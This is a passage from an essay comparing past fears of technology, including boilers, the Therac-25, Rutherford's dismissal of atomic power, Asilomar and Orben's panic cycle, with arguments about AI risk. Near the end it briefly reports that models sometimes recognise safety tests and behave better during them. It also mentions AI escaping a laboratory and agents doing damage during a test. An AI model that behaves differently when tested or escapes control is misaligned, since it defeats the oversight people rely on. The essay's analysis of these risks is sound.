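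Samuel was right about the machine's purpose, though. The program played to win at checkers because he had designed it to, and practice did not change that goal. Wiener exaggerated when he said that such programs escaped from their makers' completely effective control. Samuel could not predict its moves or beat it, but it could do nothing worse than win a game, and he could still switch it off.

Samuel told Burck that the machine beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring. But if checking a machine's reasoning takes years, nobody can do it before the machine acts, which was Wiener's point about speed. This doesn't matter in checkers, where a bad move can only lose the game.

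Samuel did not change his mind. In his comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (c. 1981) called Wiener's later concern "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He pointed out that Wiener had been fairly relaxed about computers in 1952, partly because he believed, wrongly, that they would always be severely limited. In another draft, Samuel admitted that the newer machines would have made Wiener more worried.

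### A reassuring slogan

Computer companies had a commercial reason to agree with Samuel. Around 1957, Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote a chess program for the company's 704 computer. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, as quoted by NCCU, a Taiwanese university, describes the reaction. Stockholders asked IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they set out to make such programs seem less powerful. According to McCorduck, their sales campaign portrayed the computer as nothing but a quick moron.

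IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, tells a similar story about Nathaniel Rochester, the chief engineer of an earlier IBM computer. In this version, he came back from the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI forecasting that within 20 years machines would do any work a man could do, which terrified IBM's customers. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) does name Rochester as one of the four researchers who proposed the conference. But the forecast comes from a book Herbert Simon published in 1965, so the story can't be accurate as it stands.

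Other evidence fits McCorduck's account without proving it. IBM cared enough about public opinion of computers to pay for Lee's survey. Samuel was working at IBM when he wrote, in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But IBM did not hide his work. It had him photographed playing checkers against one of its computers, and in 1964 he was still advising its director of research and explaining his program to *Fortune*. The company seems to have changed how it talked about AI more than it suppressed the research. Samuel probably meant what he wrote, since he was still saying it years after he left IBM.

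By the 1970s some computer enthusiasts were tired of hearing that a computer is an obedient slave that can do only what it is told. A 1977 book from Creative Computing called this "the stupid computer myth" and described it as persistent and damaging because it limited how people thought about computers.

The slogan is true in the sense that a working computer carries out its program. But customers could easily take it to mean that a computer will do only what they want, which also depends on somebody having told it the right thing.

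### What happened to work

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted that computers would bring an "abrupt and final" end to the demand for people who did purely repetitive factory work. In a passage that Language Log reprints, he wrote that somebody with only physical power to sell would have nothing worth buying. He thought the resulting unemployment would be far worse than in the Depression of the 1930s.

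Others shared his concern. In 1964 a group of 34 intellectuals, including the chemist Linus Pauling, signed a statement called *The Triple Revolution*, which was mainly about automation and unemployment. Over 500 newspapers and magazines discussed it, according to *Modern Age*. American trade unions campaigned for a 30-hour week at the same pay.

The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a division between "structuralists", who thought automation was the main cause of unemployment, and "expansionists", who blamed weak demand. If the expansionists were right, more spending should bring jobs back even while companies kept installing machines. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War then rose. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. American factories employed a record 19.5 million people in 1979, almost thirty years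 after Wiener's prediction.

So the fear of mass unemployment was wrong, at least for those decades, though some people still lost their jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a later job market shaped like an hourglass, with more jobs in fields such as finance and food service and fewer in between. Some of the people in the middle were worse off, even though the total number of jobs grew.

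### What happened to privacy

In October 1970 a reader wrote to the magazine Computers and Automation about ordinary people's fear of having personal information kept on computers. The reader argued that a computer only makes information easier to store and find, and doesn't change its quality. That is true, but paper files had protected people partly because they were slow to search and hard to move.

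The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta had collected information about Americans since 1899. Its plans to put the files on computers alarmed Congress, which in 1970 passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, giving people some rights over their records. The company later changed its name to Equifax. In 2017 hackers got into its computers through a software flaw it had failed to fix and took personal details of about 147 million people, in most cases including their Social Security numbers. To steal that many records on paper, at one five-gram sheet per person, the thieves would have had to carry away about 735 tonnes.

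The people who worried about computer files in 1970 were right, although many of them feared governments and snooping officials more than thieves.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the clearest case of a computer doing what it was programmed to do with terrible results. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson, who had compared software to steam boilers, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner and published the findings in 1993.

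The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target. Without the target in the way, that beam could kill a patient.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and finished typing within the roughly eight seconds the program took to set the machine's magnets, and the program failed to register the change properly. The machine moved the target away for electron treatment but kept the stronger beam. It then stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported that the patient had received too small a dose. The operator was used to minor stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months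 later.

The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the position of the equipment whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The program then skipped the check, and the operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

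Samuel's argument is correct about both accidents, since the computer had no will and carried out its instructions exactly. Wiener's remarks about speed are more useful, because the beam delivered the overdose in less than a second, too fast for any operator to stop it. His warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose applies less well, because the Therac-25 had ordinary programming mistakes rather than a badly chosen goal.

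People also trusted the Therac-25's computer too much. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. When patients reported burns, the company at first insisted that an overdose was impossible. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar programming fault, but it also had separate electrical protection, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer had left most of that protection out of the Therac-25 because it expected the software to do the same job. After the accidents, it added hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the program did.

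## What do past fears of technology show about AI?

Some past fears of technology were justified, since boilers did explode and computer files did leak. Many people have still used this history to argue that AI is safe, and others to argue the opposite.

### Who made the comparison?

The steam engine is surprisingly hard to find in the original debate. Nobody in the first three rounds of Kruel's interviews mentioned it, and neither did Michael Littman or Stan Franklin, computer scientists at Rutgers and Memphis whom he interviewed separately. None of the questions in the later set that Gyrodiot reprints is about older technologies, so respondents had no obvious place to make the comparison.

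Kruel's respondents made vaguer remarks of the same kind. Hector Levesque said that it is always important to watch for risks with any technology, and that AI is no different. David Plaisted pointed out that ordinary computers carry risks too, and thought that whether a technology does good or evil depends more on governments and the people in power than on the technology itself. Levesque assumed that AI belongs with other technologies, but the Singularity Institute disputed that assumption, so his remark can't settle the disagreement.

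Littman came closest to calling the fear a technology panic, the sceptics' term for public alarm they think is exaggerated. His group demonstrated its learning algorithms on robots, and after every demonstration somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared this to being asked whether you have stopped beating your wife. He thought people asked because they did not know what the systems were doing, and he wanted them to learn enough to judge the risks themselves instead of relying on scientists for reassurance.

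In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that he saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, all of which futurists had promised when he was a child. These examples are mostly failed hopes, so they count against the claim that superintelligence must be on its way but have no bearing on whether it would be safe. The same is true of the 4,000 nuclear power plants that Brown and Duguid recalled in their reply to Joy.

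The comparison became more explicit later. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had raised alarms about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, citing electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. RISE, a Swedish research institute, says more mildly that fears about AI are often exaggerated and that society has always been able to adapt to major technological change.

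The Luddite Award's name is an odd insult for people who fear extinction from AI, because the Luddites feared losing their livelihoods, and many textile workers did lose theirs. Andreessen was more careful than his slogan, since he admitted that new technologies have often done harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. RISE is right that society adapted to the power loom, but it adapted too late to help many of the weavers.

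### Is the computer only the latest metaphor?

The steam engine also appears in a different argument, which people often confuse with the first. Some people argue that humans have always compared their minds to the most impressive machine of the day, and that the computer is just the latest such machine, so it is silly to think that computers could rival us.

In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), the philosopher John Searle gave a well-known history of comparisons between the brain and technology. When he was a child, people assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard. The neuroscientist Charles Sherrington had compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz to a mill. Searle had also heard that some ancient Greeks thought it worked like a catapult.

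This is a good reason to be suspicious when somebody says the brain is obviously a computer. But a fashionable metaphor can still be correct. People learned to describe the heart, correctly, as a pump when pumps were familiar machines.

Even if the brain turns out to be nothing like a computer, a computer might still become better than people at planning, programming or breaking into other computers. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and chess programs don't think about chess as grandmasters do, but both do their jobs extremely well. Yudkowsky would have said that a mind very unlike ours was the kind to worry about.

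There is also a technical reason to treat the computer differently from the catapult, which is that a computer can imitate other machines. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer with enough time and memory can carry out any calculation that somebody can set out in exact steps. It can therefore imitate a catapult or a telephone switchboard, whereas a catapult can't imitate a switchboard. If the brain obeys physical laws that a computer can calculate, a computer can in principle imitate a brain too. But nobody has proved that all of physics is computable, and imitating a brain might require far more computing power than anybody will ever have.

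Searle would have objected that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. This is a serious objection to the claim that a simulated mind would be conscious, but it does little to show that AI is safe. A simulated chess player still makes real moves, and a program that imitates a burglar's reasoning can break into a real bank account.

One participant in an online discussion said that people sometimes put the metaphor argument to him, and he wanted an answer for those who didn't know how computers work. He had tried the Church–Turing thesis, with little success. Someone suggested talking about agents instead, because everyone already understands opponents that pursue goals, whether they are other people or pests eating the crops. This is probably better advice, since a farmer can worry about locusts without a theory of how their minds work.

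### Rutherford's moonshine

People worried about AI had their own favourite historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while waiting at a traffic light. He applied to patent it in 1934.

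Kruel's readers brought this up almost immediately. One compared asking Franklin about AI to asking the physicist Ernst Mach about aeroplanes in 1900 or Rutherford about the atomic bomb in 1930. Another pointed out that nobody could call Rutherford ignorant, because he had split the atom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later made the story famous among AI researchers, starting with his short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014).

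Rutherford had a decent argument. Physicists in 1933 split atoms by firing protons at them. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the roughly half a million that each proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If one in a million hit, the experimenter would use 500 billion electronvolts to release 17 million, or about 0.003% as much. Einstein made the same point the following year when he compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds.

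Szilard's idea made this arithmetic irrelevant. If a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases two more neutrons, each of these can split another atom, so the reaction continues without an outside supply of neutrons. Eighty doublings are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford had shown that one method could not produce useful power, but he spoke as if he had ruled out every method. Steve Rayhawk suspected the AI researchers of making the same mistake when they judged AGI by the programs in their own laboratories.

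But Szilard nearly gave up. He did not know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer much point in maintaining the patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium, but Szilard had not heard yet. In January he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. Anyone surveying experts that Christmas would have found even the inventor of the chain reaction losing faith in it, less than seven years before Hiroshima.

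The example shows that eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible in their own field, but not that they usually are. Most physicists dismissed cold fusion in 1989, and they were right. In the discussion of Hayes's interview, a reader answered the Rutherford story with a case of excessive optimism, the attempt by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such system can prove even all the truths of arithmetic. The reader suggested that self-improving AI might turn out to be impossible too.

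Physicists also faced a fear of total destruction, and they addressed it with calculations rather than comparisons to past fears of technology. Nobody has yet managed such a calculation for AI. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculation and thought it extremely unlikely. A fuller report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in 1946 compared the energy such a reaction would produce with the energy the hot air would lose, and found that the losses were always greater.

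The calculation was possible because physicists had equations for how hot gas radiates. Physicists with good equations could still get the answer wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific produced a blast of 15 megatons instead of the roughly six its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. AI researchers have no equation for what a more capable machine will try to do, so they can't yet settle the question in either of these ways.

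### The other meeting at Asilomar

When the AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009, *The New York Times* noted that leading biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a laboratory version of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. He postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain kinds of work.

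About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. Harmless work needed only an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The geneticist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not grow without chemicals the laboratory supplied, much like the "vitamin architecture" that engineers later proposed for nanomachines. The American government issued rules along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

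Both sides can cite this episode. Nobody is known to have died because a recombinant organism escaped from a laboratory, so it looks like a false alarm, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But the researchers also stopped, found out more, and then resumed, which looks like a model of how to handle an uncertain danger. We can't tell from the absence of accidents which reading is right, because a harmless technology and a dangerous one handled well would both have led to it.

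The later safety record is better evidence. Accidents did not become more common when the rules were relaxed and thousands more laboratories took up the work, as they should have if the bacteria had been dangerous. So the fear was probably exaggerated, but biologists only know this because they began with strict rules and loosened them in stages. They also gave up very little, since the pause lasted months and nobody was yet making money from the technique.

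This would be difficult to repeat with AI. The biologists could name the experiments that worried them and weaken the organism without spoiling the research, whereas an AI company that weakens its model makes its product worse.

### How much does alarm tell us?

Suppose that 5% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that the public becomes alarmed about 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they reflect the sceptics' complaint that people worry about nearly every new technology.

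Out of 10,000 technologies, 500 are dangerous, and people are alarmed about 475 of them. They are also alarmed about 8,550 of the 9,500 harmless ones. If all you know about a technology is that it alarms people, the chance that it is dangerous is

475 ÷ (475 + 8,550) = 5.3%

The alarm has raised the estimate only from 5% to 5.3%, so sceptics are right that public alarm about AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. But it doesn't lower the estimate below the original 5% either, so many sceptics are wrong to treat it as a sign that AI is safe. It would lower the estimate only if people were *more* likely to be alarmed by harmless technologies than by dangerous ones.

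For example, somebody asked about Skynet every time Littman demonstrated his robots, which were harmless. Because the question always came up, it was not evidence about the robots, and it would not have been evidence even if they had been dangerous.

Who is alarmed makes a considerable difference. The table again uses invented rates and starts from 5%.

| Who is alarmed | Alarmed about harmless technologies | Alarmed about dangerous ones | Chance of danger, given the alarm |
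|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 90% | 95% | 5.3% |
| Critics who choose their targets | 50% | 80% | 7.8% |
| The people building it | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Builders who gain from sounding alarming | 40% | 50% | 6.2% |

Steam-engine makers rarely said that their own engines might kill everybody, so it is unusual for the heads of AI companies to give a sizeable chance of catastrophe, as Dario Amodei did. The third row suggests taking such warnings seriously. People who call them marketing are in effect choosing the fourth row. They may be partly right, but that row doesn't fit researchers who gave similar warnings long before there was anything to sell.

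The starting figure of 5% matters more than any of this, and it has to come from something other than the history of panics, such as a count of how past technologies turned out or an argument about AI itself.

### Fifty technologies and no extinction

Counting seems simple, because no technology has ever made humans extinct. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. You add one imaginary case in which it happened and one in which it didn't, then take the proportion. If people have introduced 50 major technologies, and none caused extinction, the estimate for the next is

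(0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 1.9%

A 1.9% chance of killing eight billion people is low but hardly comforting, since it amounts to about 150 million expected deaths. When Kruel asked about extinction, Franklin called the probability tiny but added that the harm would be so great that the expected loss was really difficult to estimate.

However, the 1.9% is not very reliable, because it comes entirely from the imaginary extinction that Laplace's rule adds to the record. With no history at all, the rule gives a new technology a 50% chance of ending the human race, which is absurd for an ordinary household tool. Starting instead with one imaginary extinction in 1,000 imaginary cases gives about 0.1% after the same 50 technologies. The answer also depends on how you count technologies. If the railway, the steamship and the steam loom are separate technologies, there may have been 500, and Laplace's rule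 gives 0.2%. If they are all part of the steam engine and there have been only ten, it gives 8.3%.

Littman told Kruel that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2050, and joked that he also expected P = NP that year, which would mean that computers had a fast method for a huge class of problems that most experts think have none. Known methods for one of these problems take time proportional to cⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, and over the decades researchers had found methods with smaller and smaller values of c. Littman had once drawn a line through these values, and it fell below 1 in 2050. The line fitted the past rather well, but the trend can't continue that far, because a computer would then solve bigger problems faster than smaller ones.

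Another difficulty with counting extinctions is that only survivors can do it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each invent 50 technologies. If each invention has a 2% chance of killing everybody on its planet, the inhabitants of about 364 planets survive. If the chance is only 0.1%, those of about 951 survive. In either case, a historian on any surviving planet would count 50 technologies and no extinctions.

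Philosophers disagree about what the historian should conclude. One view is that the clean record is no evidence about the risk, because she could not have seen any other. Another is that it is evidence, because her planet might not have survived, and its survival is 2.6 times as likely if inventions are fairly safe. On this view, if she began by thinking the two levels of risk equally probable, she should now be about 72% sure of the lower one. The second view seems more natural, but it supports only modest reassurance, rather than the overwhelming reassurance people tend to draw from thousands of years of survival.

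The problem doesn't arise with smaller disasters, because people survive to count them, and technology's record on those is much worse. More than a million people die on the roads every year, and cigarettes, which machines have rolled since the 1880s, kill several times as many. Suppose five of the 50 technologies have each killed at least a million people. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 6 in 52, or about 12%, that the next one will too.

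### Which technologies should count?

The career of one engineer, Thomas Midgley, offers examples to support almost any conclusion about fears of technology. In 1921, while working at General Motors, he found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, newspapers called the product "loony gas", and several places banned it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison people in busy streets. A government committee found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, and it was back on sale in 1926. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

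Midgley then helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, which he demonstrated in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle. People welcomed them with hardly any alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Both of Midgley's inventions did harm all over the world, although people had panicked about only one of them.

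People can make past fears of technology look foolish by citing train speed and novels, or justified by citing leaded petrol and asbestos. Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis" applies to both choices. AI also belongs to several classes. It is a machine, a kind of software, something people can copy, and possibly the first thing since the Neanderthals to compete with humans at thinking. That last class has only a few members, most of which died out.

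A better approach is to ask why the old technologies turned out to be manageable and then check whether AI has the same features. Critics of the comparison often say that the printing press, the calculator and Google Maps were well understood, were built for limited purposes, and could not act on their own or improve themselves.

Some of this is wrong about the past. For decades engineers did not understand why boilers burst, and steam engines had many uses, including pumping mines, driving mills and pulling trains. A more accurate explanation is that people survived their ignorance of boilers because each explosion was confined to one place and obvious to everyone nearby. An uninspected boiler could kill a hundred people, but it had no means of concealing a crack from an inspector or continuing to do harm in another town.

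Steam engines differ from AI in that they lack autonomy. Their safeguards relied on the engine not responding to them. AI developers can't rely on that, since models sometimes recognise a safety test and behave better during it. Testing, which finally made boilers safe, may therefore give false results for AI, though this doesn't show that AI will be catastrophic.

### Orben's cycle

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, tried to explain why technology panics keep happening. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, was writing about children and smartphones, and she starts with the radio. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Few parents today would mind if their children spent the evening listening to radio plays. Orben named her cycle after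 Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to roll a boulder up a hill for ever, and she described four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular with people whom society wants to protect, usually children, and a panic begins.
2. Politicians respond to the panic and ask scientists for evidence.
3. The scientists start again from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
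4. They make too little progress to guide policy before the next technology arrives, and people start to worry about that instead.

In Orben's account, people stop worrying about the radio because television arrives, and nobody has to establish that the radio was harmless. The end of a panic is therefore almost as poor a guide as its beginning to whether the technology was harmful. The fear of AI may pass like the others, but that would not show that it was mistaken. Anyone who cites past panics about radio, novels or comics still has to show that those fears were mistaken.

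Researchers can sometimes test whether a fear of technology is justified. Orben and her colleague Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This is a good reason to worry less about the average teenager's screen use, though an average can hide a few who suffer badly. Researchers needed large surveys and careful statistics to learn this, and could not have learned it from the history of radio.

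Her cycle fits some worries about AI well. Parents and politicians are asking what chatbots do to children, and psychologists are collecting data from scratch again. The cycle fits the fear of losing control of AI much less well. That fear has little to do with children, many of the people who hold it build the technology, and no newer invention has drawn their attention away. Wiener had this fear in 1960 and Omohundro had it in 2008, so it has lasted too long to be a craze, though it may still be wrong.

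Her third stage is perhaps the most relevant to AI, because AI companies release new models every few months and researchers who start again with each one will always be late.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, which makes a much better argument from history than anyone made in the 2000s. It claims that powerful technologies spread through society in a particular way and that AI will do the same, rather than that people always panic. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

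They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. AI researchers can invent methods quickly, but changing how people and institutions work usually takes decades because it depends on training, law, trust and reorganisation. This change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

Their historical model is the electric motor, which replaced the steam engine in factories. The economist Paul David described this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through a long shaft and belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a big motor, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building around the work instead of the shaft. Around 1900,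 nearly twenty years after the first public power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The large rise in productivity came in the 1920s.

If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to notice accidents and write rules, as they did with boilers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than "intelligence", and that people have always used tools to increase their power. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They would control AI with methods engineers already know, such as monitoring, automatic cut-outs and giving each system only the access it needs.

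They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal its makers did not intend with terrible results, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think nobody would put a machine in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, so one that misread its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail early. They also think that safer companies often do better against their competitors. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise closed its taxi service after a bad accident, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

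The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes an intelligence explosion within a few years, published the most direct reply in July 2025. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argued that AI was already spreading much faster than the theory allows. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started asking chatbots questions without waiting for their institutions to reorganise, sometimes against the rules. Alexander and his colleagues also argued that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research without waiting for others to adopt it.

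This second point is the more damaging one. Diffusion through the economy took decades because millions of people had to change what they did. An AI company can automate its own laboratory without waiting for anyone outside it to change, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that its own automation is well under way. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the results of research still have to spread outside the laboratory, where the old limits apply. That is a good answer about economic growth, but a weaker one about a machine that escapes the laboratory by itself.

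In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a machine would not be normal if it arrived and companies put it to use in the near future. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that people should not yet let AI run critical systems. This is an important concession because it limits the comparison with electricity to the period before AGI, while the warnings of 2000 to 2013 were about what happens after it. The two groups still disagree about how soon such a machine will come, if at all, and the history of electricity can't settle that question.

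Both sides can cite events from 2026 in their support. McKinsey's survey of large companies suggests that agents are spreading far faster than the electric motor did. But the survey counts a company as expanding its use of agents even if it is doing so in only one department, while David measured how much of the work motors did. The equivalent figure for AI would be much lower.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into the theory. OpenAI's response was normal enough, much like a railway company's after a crash. But Narayanan and Kapoor had expected tests to expose unreliable machines before anybody trusted them with anything important. A test did show that these agents were unreliable, but unlike the water test for boilers, it was unsafe to fail, because the agents did the damage during the test itself.
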